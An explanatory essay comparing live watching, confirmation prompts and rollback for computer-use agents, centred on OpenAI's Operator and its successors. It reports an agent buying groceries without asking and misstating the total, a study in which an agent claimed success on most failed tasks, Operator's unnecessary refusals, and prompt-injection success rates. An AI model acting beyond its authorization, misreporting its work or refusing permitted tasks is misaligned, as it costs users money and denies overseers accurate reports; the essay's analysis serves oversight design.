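# When an AI agent's mistakes cannot be undone: watching live, asking first, or rolling back

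## The argument for watching only what cannot be undone

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software as a person would, through the screen, mouse and keyboard or through a web browser. It receives screenshots or a structured description of the page and responds with clicks, scrolling and typed text. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, explain that this design is appealing because the agent can work in old or proprietary programs for which nobody has built a special connection. But its actions are ambiguous, because the effect of a click depends on which window is active, how the layout has shifted and whether a notification has just appeared. People nevertheless give these agents work with consequences outside the screen, such as ordering goods, sending messages and deleting files.

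Many products offer the user a live view of the agent's screen. The web-infrastructure company Cloudflare announced one in *Browser Run adds Live View, Human in the Loop, and Session Recordings* (2026). Developers can follow the page and its network traffic as the agent works, take over when it gets stuck at a login page, and keep a recording. Magentic-UI, the research interface studied in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), shows an interactive live view beside regular screenshots, asks for approval before irreversible actions, and ends with a summary for the user to check. But the agent was supposed to free the user's attention, and watching takes up that attention for as long as the agent runs.

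Suppose the agent is about to click "Place order". A person can step in at four moments. Before the click, a confirmation prompt shows the action and the agent waits for a yes or no. While the agent works, someone can watch live and press stop. After it finishes, someone can review the order, the agent's report, or the trace, which is the stored record of its steps. If they find a mistake, rollback can restore the state that existed before the click. Software called an action gate can also check an action in advance and allow it, block it, or refer it to a person.

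Timing limits what each control can do. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety checks, vetting a whole plan in advance requires a complete plan, which an agent that improvises does not have. Vetting each action just before it runs works for an agent that improvises, but it cannot cover steps the agent has not yet generated. Analyzing the finished trace is useful for audits but prevents no harm during the run. Zhu and Cai call it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after it has already done something irreversible.

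### Restoring, compensating, or neither

Database engineers developed most of the vocabulary for undoing actions long before AI agents existed. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) separated "protected" actions, which a system can undo when a transaction fails, from "real" ones, which nobody can undo, such as operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings. If a completed transaction turns out to be wrong, a further transaction can correct it without undoing it. Gray called this a compensating transaction. For example, an employer that has underpaid someone runs another transaction to pay the difference.

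Restoring an edited file is a simple case. If the agent overwrites a paragraph, the user can open yesterday's version and get it back. Even here, the conditions for exact restoration are strict. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) give three in *Can You Undo It?*: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the changed version. They also point out that restoring the old file can erase work a colleague did in the meantime.

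When an agent buys the wrong printer and the shop takes it back, the refund is a form of compensation, but the buyer still pays the return postage and loses a few days. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a design guide for cloud software, warns that compensation does not necessarily restore the original state, and gives the example of a customer who cancels a flight and gets less than a full refund.

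An action is irreversible here when neither the agent nor its user can undo its effects or adequately compensate for them. Sending a message becomes irreversible once the recipient has read it, because deleting the message does not make the recipient forget it.

That definition depends on the word "adequately", and experts draw the line in different places. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, list a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi, who use a five-class scale, put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in the worst class. Both can be right about different emails, since a correction can repair a wrong meeting time but not the release of a salary list to the whole company.

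Whether an action can be undone also depends on time. The point of no return is the moment when an action takes effect and can no longer be stopped. The recovery window is the period after an action when somebody can still undo it. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *GoEX*, a design for software that runs agents' actions, that an email becomes impossible to unsend after some time has passed. Similarly, a hotel booking with free cancellation until Friday can be cancelled without charge on Thursday, but by Saturday the guest owes money. In a longer process, Microsoft calls the step that serves as the point of no return the "pivot transaction". Its advice on compensation is to place irreversible steps after all the critical checks have succeeded.

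Software can also mislead people about whether an action can be undone. *TaskVM*, the system in *Task-State Governance* (2026), therefore has a rollback screen that previews which steps the system can restore and marks the effects it cannot automatically compensate for.

### The argument and the reply

With these terms in place, the argument for watching selectively is short:

1. Review of the finished work finds a mistake, though later than a watcher would have found it.
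2. Finding it late does no harm if somebody can still undo the effect.
3. So watching adds value only where nobody can undo the effect.

Versions of this reasoning appear in both engineering and law. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) accepts logging and later verification for low-risk navigation but asks for a preview, confirmation or explicit approval for high-impact actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), an analysis of the European Union's AI Act, calls later review of payments, emails to third parties and changes to live databases "structurally insufficient" if their irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

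If the argument is sound, most of what agents do needs no watcher. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 998,481 tool calls, or requests by a model to use a piece of software, from the company's customers. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, Claude, the company's own model, classified the calls, and nearly half came from software engineering, where people routinely keep old versions. The chance of an irreversible call also grows with the length of a task. If such calls occurred at random, a run of fifty tool calls would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one.

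The reply to the argument accepts all this but denies that it leads to watching. Anything that stops or undoes a bad action provides the same benefit without a watcher. The remedies in *AI Agents Under EU Law* are confirmation prompts, undo where it is technically feasible, and limits on automation that the deploying organisation can adjust, none of which requires a person to watch live. Raskin, in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, had already urged web designers to offer undo, arguing that people click through warnings by habit.

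Patil and colleagues apply the idea to agents. They argue that judging what an action did is often much easier than judging proposed code, so people should let the agent act and check afterwards, provided the action can be undone. When it can't, they fall back on "damage confinement", which means limiting in advance how bad the outcome can be. A user might let an agent read email but not send it, or let it order a pizza, which could go to the wrong address, but not give it access to a bank account. Zhai and colleagues add a reason to work on the tools. Once an agent has taken an irreversible step that conflicts with what the user wants, a better planner or model cannot fully satisfy the user. The only remedies are different tools, such as services with a cancel function, or an order of work that leaves the irreversible step until last.

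The claim that lateness does no harm when mistakes can be undone overlooks lost time. Zhai and colleagues describe a user who sees from intermediate results that the agent has misunderstood the task. Even if every file can be restored, the time spent on the wrong task cannot be recovered. Judging by Anthropic's figures, much live intervention in its coding tool, Claude Code, seems to be of this sort. Users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns. More experienced users interrupted in around 9%, even though they approved fewer actions individually. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections; another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. These reasons have little to do with reversibility. The value of such supervision depends on whether the user is waiting for the result.

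In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of people who use software agents, participants rarely monitored the agent in real time, and the oversight they discussed most was reviewing its work afterwards.

### The comparison as a formula

A little arithmetic makes it possible to compare the controls. Let p be the probability that the agent makes an error and L the loss if nobody does anything about it. Review finds the error with probability d and then recovers a share s of the loss. When review succeeds, L(1 − s) remains; when it fails, all of L remains. The expected loss is therefore

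p[d · L(1 − s) + (1 − d) · L] = pL(1 − ds).

Now add a watcher, who notices the error with probability n and, having noticed, stops it in time with probability k. The watcher saves

pL · nk(1 − ds).

The last factor is there because stopping an error that review would have repaired anyway saves nothing new. A confirmation prompt that appears with probability a, and that the user refuses with probability b when the action is wrong, saves

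pL · ab(1 − ds).

A prompt has no equivalent of k because the agent waits for an answer. Rollback raises the recoverable share from s to s′, which saves pL · d(s′ − s), so its value depends on somebody finding the error. The reply to the argument is that once a prompt is in place, the watcher adds only pL · nk(1 − ab)(1 − ds).

The numbers in the table are invented. The agent errs in one task out of twenty (p = 0.05) and each error costs $200, so the expected loss without any control is $10 per task. The watcher notices 60% of errors and stops half of those in time. The prompt appears for 90% of wrong actions, and the user refuses 70% of those.

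| Mistake | d | s | Expected loss with review alone | Watcher saves | Prompt saves | Watcher adds to a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited file, error usually found | 0.9 | 1.0 | $1.00 | $0.30 | $0.63 | $0.11 |
| Wrong order, partly refunded | 0.9 | 0.8 | $2.80 | $0.84 | $1.76 | $0.31 |
| Message already read | 0.9 | 0 | $10.00 | $3.00 | $6.30 | $1.11 |
| Edited file, error rarely found | 0.1 | 1.0 | $9.00 | $2.70 | $5.67 | $1.00 |

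The message supports the argument, since watching is worth ten times as much for it as for the file whose errors are noticed. But if the task lasts ten minutes and the watcher's time is worth $30 an hour, watching costs $5, which is more than it saves in any row. For the message, the loss would have to exceed about $333 to justify that cost, or about $900 if the agent already asked before sending. An irreversible action therefore justifies a watcher only if the loss is large or an error is likely. At the same wage, reading a prompt for ten seconds costs about eight cents, although prompts for harmless actions add to the total.

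The formula makes the simplifying but false assumption that the controls work independently of one another. Raising a by asking about more actions is likely to lower b, because people who have approved hundreds of routine requests stop reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this approval fatigue, without studying human reviewers, and finds that a guard that asks more often can end with a worse outcome. The same error may also be hard for everyone to see, so that a low d comes with a low n.

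The formula understates the value of watching live, because a person who sees a wrong order go through a second too late to stop it can still cancel it that afternoon. Finding the error early helps whenever a later review would have missed it or come after the recovery window had closed.

### Reversible mistakes that nobody finds

The last row of the table shows that the argument's first step depends on an unstated premise, that review finds the mistake. This amounts to setting d to 1 in the formula, so that only s matters. But the formula multiplies d by s, so an error that anyone could reverse in a minute causes the full loss L if nobody ever learns of it, just as an irreversible error of the same size does.

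There are good reasons to doubt that d is close to 1. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that output review cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people must assess the agent's work while it runs. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a case from a computational biology laboratory. Researchers asked an agent to compare fruit flies' speed with a light on and off, averaging first for each fly and then across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent all the others. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the output fell within the permitted tolerance and would have passed a check of the result alone.

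However, nobody was watching the run live. The researchers found the shortcut afterwards by reconstructing how the agent had worked. The case is evidence against checking results alone, but it does little to support live viewing, since someone reading the trace can spend as long as necessary on steps that a live watcher sees for only seconds. The obstacle to reading a trace is its length. Passi and Singh describe another system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Few users will read that much afterwards, and following it live would be even harder.

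Automatic checks can catch the errors they cover without relying on a person's attention. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) addresses actions that fail silently, with a plausible but wrong effect and no error message. It tests a program that examines shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) before they run. Across 9,930 commands, the program caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Its simplest checks, on syntax and on whether the named program exists, caught half of all errors with no false alarms. A well-formed command that deletes the wrong folder would pass those simple checks, so a person or a program still has to compare the action with what the user wanted.

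For a reversible mistake, a low d is mainly a reason to improve the review. It becomes a reason to watch live when the error is visible on screen but leaves little evidence in the result or the trace, or when it does further damage before the review.

### Sudden and gradual damage

Some actions do all their damage at once. If an agent is about to send a message to the wrong address, a watcher can stop it only in the moments before it clicks "Send", while the address is visible in the recipient field. Agents act quickly and don't indicate which click matters, so k is small. After the click, the watcher can start repairs but can no longer stop the action. A prompt suits such actions better because it pauses the agent before the click, which gives the person time to check.

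Other actions do their damage gradually. An agent might enter the wrong discount in 400 customer records, one every three seconds, over twenty minutes. A watcher who stops it after two minutes loses 40 records and saves 360. Here k is better understood as the share of the loss that stopping prevents. If the damage builds evenly over a time T and the watcher stops it at time t, that share is 1 − t/T, or 90% in this case. A watcher can limit harm that has already begun only if the damage is gradual and the stop button works.

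Prompts work poorly in this case. A single question at the start ("Update discounts for 400 customers?") would match the user's request without revealing the error, while 400 separate questions would cause approval fatigue. Damage confinement is still an answer to the objection. Making the agent pause after its first twenty records would keep the loss smaller than it was with the watcher, as long as somebody looks at those twenty.

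Damage can also spread from one step to the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long tasks, distinguishes contamination, in which the agent keeps a wrong state and reuses it, from a cascade, in which one error influences several later events. Passi and Singh similarly argue that small early failures compound until they become expensive or irreversible, and that discovering them after the run reduces or removes the chance to intervene. Say the agent copies a wrong price into a spreadsheet and, ten minutes later, quotes that price in an email to a client. The spreadsheet can still be corrected, but once the client has read the email, a review of the finished work comes too late to undo the damage. Someone watching live would have had ten minutes to catch the price, as would a reviewer if the agent had stopped for a check of the spreadsheet before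 writing to the client.

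## OpenAI's Operator: asking first and requiring the user to watch

OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, in January 2025, at first only for American subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan. The launch announcement, *Introducing Operator* (2025), describes an agent with its own browser, which the user could see and take over at any time. Operator asked before certain actions, and on certain websites it worked only while the user was present. OpenAI also published the mistakes the model made without either control, so readers can consider which mistakes each control would have caught.

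### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the launch, distinguishes the user's task from the actions that make it up. OpenAI graded both on how much they could harm the user or others and on how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome. In the report's example, a task to buy shoes, searching for shoes and opening the checkout page commit the user to nothing. Completing the purchase may leave them with the wrong pair, so OpenAI required a safeguard at that step, as it did for sending emails and deleting calendar events. It did not allow Operator to buy or sell stocks at all.

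OpenAI classified mistakes by severity as well as reversibility. It lists a typo in a sent email as a very minor mistake, even though the email can't be taken back, and puts transferring a large sum to the wrong party at the opposite end of the scale.

Operator relied mainly on confirmation prompts to prevent mistakes. OpenAI trained the model to prepare an action, stop before the final step, and ask the user for approval. In one published example, the user wants to email a request for a password reset. Operator drafts the message, leaves it open on the screen, and asks whether to send it. The user can take as long as they like to read the address and the text. But the model decides when to ask, so if it mistakes a harmful step for a harmless one, it will take that step without asking.

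OpenAI also trained Operator to decline some tasks outright, such as banking transactions and decisions on job applications. On a set of artificial test cases, the model refused 94% of the tasks it should have refused. Because OpenAI had tuned it to be especially cautious, it also refused requests unnecessarily. On a general test of chat requests, Operator avoided unnecessary refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model OpenAI had built it on.

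Operator asked the user to take over the browser to enter passwords and payment details and to solve CAPTCHAs. It took no screenshots while the user was typing. This kept the password from the model, but once the user had signed in and handed the browser back, the agent could do whatever the account allowed, including pay with any saved credit card.

On sensitive sites such as email services, Operator required the user to supervise it, which OpenAI called watch mode. If the user became inactive or moved to another page, Operator paused and showed a notice offering to keep the task paused or to monitor it. This check could confirm that somebody was at the computer, but not that they had read the address in the recipient field. Researchers have tested whether people who are watching notice errors, in a study of 48 people supervising a browser agent.

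Operator asked for confirmation before certain actions and used watch mode, which required the user to supervise it, on certain websites. It could therefore require supervision while it was only reading email, and require none while it was filling a shopping basket. OpenAI required supervision for email because the agent might share sensitive information from the account, either by mistake or because of a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the agent in a web page or message. OpenAI collected 31 such attacks to which earlier versions had been vulnerable. Without protection, 62% of them succeeded against the model, and after training 23% did. The company judged only one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and both watch mode and a separate program that scanned the screen for attacks covered it.

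There is a good argument for using the site as the trigger. Checking the address is enough to identify a site such as mail.google.com, whereas deciding whether an action is risky takes judgement, and the model sometimes gets it wrong. So when the model failed to ask on an email site, the user was at least present.

### Five serious errors in a hundred tasks

To measure how often the model made mistakes by itself, OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 prompts similar to the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which were easy to reverse within a few minutes. OpenAI calls the other five "to some degree, irreversible or possibly severe". It describes each in a single line, so any judgment about what a person would have noticed has to be based on how such tasks usually look on a screen.

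In one case the model sent an email to the wrong recipient. A prompt handles this error better than watching does, even though it is the error that best fits the argument for watching. A prompt that displayed the full address would have shown the mistake to a user who knew the right one, though "Send the email to Anna?" would not have helped someone with two Annas among their contacts. A user who was watching would have had only the moments before the click on "Send" to read the same address.

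In two cases the model removed labels from emails in bulk. Removing a label, the tag people use to sort messages, deletes no messages, but it erases the record of which ones carried the label. A confirmation prompt would have revealed the mistake only if it stated the label and the number of messages, and perhaps not even then. In OpenAI's own example of a prompt for a bulk action, the user asks Operator to delete all emails under a certain label, and Operator replies that it has selected all of them and is about to delete them. Operator could have given the same reply if it had selected the wrong emails, and only the screenshot beside the reply would have shown the error.

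A user watching the inbox might have seen the labels vanish, but only after the change had happened. The inbox also shows only one page of messages at a time, while a bulk action can reach thousands. The better remedy is to save a list of the affected messages before the change, so that software could put every label back. This list would meet the first of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration, a full record of the earlier state.

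The model also set a medication reminder for the wrong date. A confirmation prompt that displayed the date would have given the user a fair chance to catch the error, although the model might not have treated a reminder as an action that needs confirmation. A user watching live might well have missed the error because the date looked plausible. Unlike the email, the reminder was still easy to correct after the agent had finished, and the harm would have become irreversible only when the person missed a dose. This makes it a case for reviewing the result before the medicine is due.

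The last error was a wrong item in a food delivery order. The user could have caught it by reading a prompt that listed the basket or by checking the live view during checkout. Otherwise, they could still cancel until the kitchen started cooking. After that, they might get a refund, but they would not get the meal they wanted.

Live watching would probably not have been the best control for any of the five mistakes. A watcher could have seen each one begin, but a well-written confirmation prompt would have given the user more time to think about the email, the reminder and the food order, and the user could have restored the labels from a saved record.

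### What the 92% and the 90% measure

All this assumes that the prompt appears. OpenAI tested this on 607 tasks from 20 categories of risky action and reports an average recall of 92%, meaning that the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it, on average. If the misses were spread evenly, the model went ahead without asking in about 49 of the 607 tasks.

The 92% average can hide categories in which the model rarely asks. If every category counted equally, a model that always asked in 18 categories and asked only one time in five in the other two would also score 92%. Recall also doesn't count unnecessary prompts, so a model that asked before every click would score 100% but drive its users to approve without reading. Because recall measures only the model's behaviour, the 92% estimates a in the formula for expected loss, the probability that a prompt appears, but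 not b, the probability that the user refuses when the action is wrong.

OpenAI also states that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by approximately 90%, a figure that seems to include the user's response. Taken at face value, this leaves 1.3 of the 13 errors per 100 tasks and 0.5 of the five serious ones, or one serious error in 200 tasks. But OpenAI does not explain how it arrived at the estimate or whether real users answered the prompts. With a at 0.92, a 90% cut requires b to be about 0.98, which means users would have to refuse nearly every prompt about a wrong action. In a test with 1,053 participants, researchers measured how often people actually refuse bad prompts.

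The table shows how much depends on that assumption. It uses OpenAI's error counts and its 92%, and varies only the user.

| Wrong actions the user refuses when asked | Errors left per 100 tasks | Serious errors left per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 98% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| No prompts at all | 13.0 | 5.0 |

At ten tasks a week, the agent would make two or three serious errors a year in the 98% row, about nine in the 70% row, and 26 without prompts. These numbers are rough. Five errors in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 11%. The calculation also treats every error as one that calls for a prompt, which is doubtful for the medication reminder.

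Even a user who checked every confirmation prompt perfectly would miss the 0.4 serious errors per 100 tasks that occur without a prompt. Only a control that does not rely on the model's judgement can catch those, and watch mode was one. If, as before, a watcher notices 60% of errors and stops half of those in time, watching would prevent 0.12 of the 0.4, or one serious error in roughly 830 tasks. Few people would watch that many tasks to prevent one error. Requiring users to watch only on a few sensitive sites would be more worthwhile, provided that the errors without prompts happen on those sites.

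### The eggs nobody ordered

About two weeks after the launch, one such error happened on a site where Operator did not require the user to watch. Geoffrey Fowler describes it in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), and the AI Incident Database's *Instacart* page dates it to February 7, 2025. Fowler gave Operator his address and asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He also signed in to his grocery delivery accounts so that it could search them, without thinking about the credit cards saved there.

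Operator found eggs for $5.99 at one shop, which had a minimum order of $20. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator instead switched to the delivery service Instacart and kept clicking, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and added a tip, a bag charge, and delivery, service and priority fees, which brought the total to $31.43. The eggs arrived at his door.

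A confirmation prompt would almost certainly have prevented this, since Fowler had asked for a search and any question about placing an order would have shown him the misunderstanding. OpenAI's rules required a prompt before every purchase, but the model did not ask. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It promised stricter requirements for transactions and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask by default.

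A confirmation prompt might still have misled Fowler about the price. Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout page hid some of the fees. If it had asked for permission using that figure, a user who wanted the eggs would have approved a price more than a third too low. Operator made a similar mistake when Fowler had it look for a cheaper internet plan. It reported a plan for $13 a month, but the browser window showed "-$13", meaning $13 less than he was paying. He looked at the window only because the price seemed too good to be true. Both times, Fowler got the correct figure from a source other than Operator's report (the card alert for the eggs and the web page for the internet plan).

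If Fowler had stayed to watch, he would have had more than one chance to step in, because the checkout involved a tip, a priority fee and an offer of membership, which Operator declined. But he had no reason to expect a purchase and so no reason to stay. Operator carried on after he left, which suggests that watch mode did not cover Instacart. If it had, Operator would have paused as soon as he left, even if nobody had noticed an error. It would also have paused every harmless grocery search when the user left.

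OpenAI's later tests suggest improvement on payments in particular. When OpenAI gave Operator a new model in May 2025, it reported a confirmation rate of 94%, against 92% for the old model, and said the new one asked before 100% of the financial transactions in the test (OpenAI, 2025). In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published in July, Operator's successor scored 91.0% overall, which OpenAI considers too low because of flaws in the test. The two Operator models now scored 90.8% and 92.1% on the same test, so a difference of a point or two between reports means little. For critical actions, the successor asked before 100% of payments and changes to who can open a document, and before 99.9% of important messages.

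The pattern was much the same a year later. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of a 2026 model's safety report, the blogger thezvi reports confirmation rates of 94% in general and almost 100% for financial transactions and high-stakes messages. He worries that these results may not carry over to risks nobody knew to look for. The egg purchase illustrates the problem, because a test of purchases normally starts from a request to buy something, and Fowler had not asked to buy anything.

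### What the buyer can get back

How much money a buyer recovers after a wrong purchase depends on what the agent bought and where. The simplest remedy is to cancel before the seller packs the goods. The buyer may have a day to do this with shoes, but only minutes with groceries delivered within the hour. Fowler learned of his order quickly because his card company sends instant alerts. Someone who waited for the monthly statement would have learned of it too late to cancel.

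After delivery, the buyer can ask the shop to take the goods back. In Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026), an interviewee named Maher imagines that his agent has bought a blazer from the clothing chain Gap by mistake. He would probably complain to Gap and expect a refund, regardless of its terms on errors by AI agents. Gap might well refund him out of goodwill, to keep a loyal customer. Another interviewee told Fortune that no standards exist for who is liable when an agent buys something the user didn't ask for.

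Disputing the charge with the card company might not succeed. American law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but a charge counts as unauthorized only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card and the cardholder received no benefit. Fowler had signed Operator in to an account that held his card, and he had received the eggs. A bank could use both facts against him, although how the rule applies to purchases made by software is unsettled.

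Consumers in the European Union are better off because the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 lets them withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of receiving the goods. They don't have to give a reason, so they don't have to prove that an agent made a mistake. The seller refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, but not the extra cost of express delivery, and the buyer normally pays for return shipping. The right doesn't cover goods that spoil quickly, which probably include fresh eggs, or hotel rooms, rental cars, catering and leisure activities booked for a specific date. The exceptions for bookings matter because bookings are a large part of what companies advertise browser agents for. OpenAI's launch partners for Operator included the restaurant booking service OpenTable, the travel site Priceline and the ticket seller StubHub.

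The recoverable share s in the formula can be close to 1 when an agent orders shoes in Paris and close to 0 when it buys concert tickets, even though the agent clicks the same kind of button. A rule that requires a prompt before every purchase ignores this difference, but a prompt takes so little effort that this is acceptable.

### Approving limits in advance

A user can also give approval before the task begins by setting a limit. Google announced a technical standard for this, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. The user signs a digital document, called a mandate, with a cryptographic key. The shop and the payment company can then verify who agreed to what and detect any later changes.

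If the user is present at the end of the task, they sign a mandate that lists the exact items and the price. Signing it works like answering a confirmation prompt, but leaves a permanent record. If they expect to be away, they sign a different kind of mandate at the start, with conditions such as "a dozen eggs, at most $10 including delivery, by Friday". The agent may then buy without asking again if the order meets them.

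A payment system that enforced such a mandate would have rejected a $31.43 order even if nobody was watching and no prompt appeared on the screen. Fowler had asked only for a search, so the system would have had an even simpler reason to reject the order: he would have signed no mandate to buy anything. The check does not rely on the model to recognise a risky step, because other software compares the order with the limit. This is a form of the damage confinement that Patil and colleagues recommend.

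The protection covers only payments that pass through the protocol. An agent that clicks through an ordinary checkout with a saved card, as Operator did, never has to present a mandate. A limit also covers only what the user thought to write down. If it mentioned only the restaurant and the cost, the agent could still order the wrong dish, like the one on OpenAI's list of errors, as long as the price was within the limit. After such a mistake, the signature would still give the buyer and the bank evidence of what the user had authorized.

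### What replaced Operator

OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, a product with more tools, in July 2025. The new agent kept watch mode but made it stricter by requiring the user to supervise the rest of the run once the agent was working in a sensitive place, such as a signed-in email or bank account. OpenAI said this was the arrangement "at launch" and that it might reconsider. In other situations, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside summary of the product, the agent could ask the user for feedback and in some cases carry on if none came.

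ChatGPT agent has since disappeared too. A notice on OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* directs users to ChatGPT Work, which the company introduced on July 9, 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) promotes an agent that works on a project for hours and runs scheduled tasks while the user is away. That purpose is hard to reconcile with a rule that stops the agent whenever the user leaves.

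For websites, ChatGPT Work uses a browser on a remote computer. OpenAI at first reduced the risk by limiting what this browser could do. According to the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser cannot sign in to websites or complete payments, and a task that requires either one stops. The same page lists what users should check before they confirm an action: the website and the recipient, the item, date or reservation, any change in price, and the action itself. A user who made these checks would have had a good chance of catching Operator's misaddressed email, its misdated reminder and its wrong dish. The list does not include the number of items that a bulk change affects, which a user would have needed to check to catch the mistake with the removed labels.

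By late November 2026 the restrictions had loosened. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent can work in signed-in accounts and continue after the user has closed the computer. It should ask for confirmation before any action that could be hard to reverse or that creates a financial, legal or similar commitment, such as a booking or a payment. Permission to visit a website is set separately and does not remove these prompts. OpenAI tells users to stop the task if the agent opens the wrong site, but the page neither requires them to watch nor mentions watch mode. Users who want to watch can use the desktop app's built-in browser, where they and ChatGPT can see the same page, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

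Users can also still take over from the agent, though a reviewer for MacStories found this unreliable in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. He tried it in August 2026, soon after OpenAI had added sign-in. Sometimes the agent asked him to take over and he could not, because the interface had frozen or the login form did not appear. It worked better on his phone. A user who needs to take control in a hurry would rely on the same interface.

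OpenAI has meanwhile added an action gate called auto-review, in which one of its models checks important actions before they happen. *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of OpenAI's September 2026 model, includes results from computer tasks that the company chose because they encourage misbehaviour. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 22.0% without the gate and 4.3% with it, where a lower score means fewer bad outcomes. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% and 1.8%. The gate removed most of the older model's failures but only a quarter of the newer one's, perhaps because those that remain are harder to recognise. Because the tasks were deliberately difficult, the percentages are not error rates for everyday use and cannot be compared directly with Operator's 13 errors in 100.

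The same announcement shows why a person would struggle to replace such a gate. In a simulation of long office tasks, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, so paying someone $30 an hour to watch would cost $20 per task. With that model, OpenAI also extended a monitoring system to all tool use by outside customers. The system examines the model's reasoning and actions and can stop activity that looks unauthorized. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues. At the end of September, an addition to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced "dots", agents that no user could watch throughout because they are always on.

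### Rules for developers

Companies that build their own agents on these models have to supply many of the controls themselves. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, sorts actions into three levels of approval. The agent must hand control to the user for the final step of changing a password and for bypassing a browser's security warning. It must ask immediately before it deletes data, sends a message, completes a payment or installs newly downloaded software. It can upload or rename files and log in to a site that the user named without asking again if the original request gave permission.

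The guide also advises developers to have the agent do as much safe work as it can and ask for approval right before the risky step, when the details are settled and the user can judge them. The agent may combine several clearly defined actions in one prompt, which reduces the number of prompts and the risk of approval fatigue, but it should not include vague future steps. OpenAI recommends keeping a person involved in purchases, work in signed-in accounts, destructive actions and "anything hard to reverse", but does not require that person to watch a screen.

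In the older version of the tool, the model requested one action at a time. It now sends a batch of actions, and the developer's software runs the whole batch before taking the next screenshot. If the live view consists of those screenshots, watching is harder because several clicks can happen between them. A gate can still inspect the batch before anything runs.

Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build on the Gemini models, takes a similar approach. A safety system marks each proposed action as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation. Its categories include payments, messages, new accounts, legal terms, and changes to files or sensitive records. Google also supplies sample instructions for the agent to fill in the whole form, stop before the final irreversible click, and ask the user to confirm. The user then sees the complete order or message, as in Operator's prompts.

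Developers can switch some of these protections off. Google's example is an agent that archives old log files with the category for data changes disabled. That may be sensible if the files are backed up, but the guide leaves it to the developer to know whether they are. The developer's own program must also relay the agent's confirmation requests to the user. In Google's sample code, the function for this prints the reason for the prompt and then returns "CONTINUE" as a placeholder. If a developer copied the sample and forgot to replace that line, the program would approve the agent's requests without asking the user.

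## Reviewing finished work: what people and agents miss

Fixing a reversible mistake can wait until the agent has finished only if somebody finds the mistake before the recovery window closes and can redo the work with little effort. Researchers have tested how often people and software find such mistakes, and how much time late discovery adds.

### What an agent's "done" is worth

A user who returns to a finished task usually starts with the agent's report. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) examined how reliable that report is, using an agent that attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a standard test of desktop work such as editing images and spreadsheets. The agent scored 82.9 on average, above the 72.4 recorded for people. It fully completed 290 tasks and failed 71. It claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 failures, and 61 of those claims mentioned no problem. The agent also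 had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the underlying model.

These claims carried almost no information, since the agent completed 80.3% of all the tasks and 80.7% of the ones it claimed to have completed. The claims were less reliable in long runs, falling from 88% correct when made within ten steps to 41% when made after fifty. Only seven of the 71 failures ended without a success claim, so a user who relied on the report alone would have a d of about 0.1, which was the invented value for an error that review rarely finds.

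The agent's reasoning during a run was often more accurate than its report. In one failed run it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" and then declared the task done. In another it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, and then claimed success. Such remarks appeared in 83% of the failed runs but also in 45% of the successful ones, so a reader of the trace could treat them only as a reason to look closer. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence that the false reports were deliberate deception.

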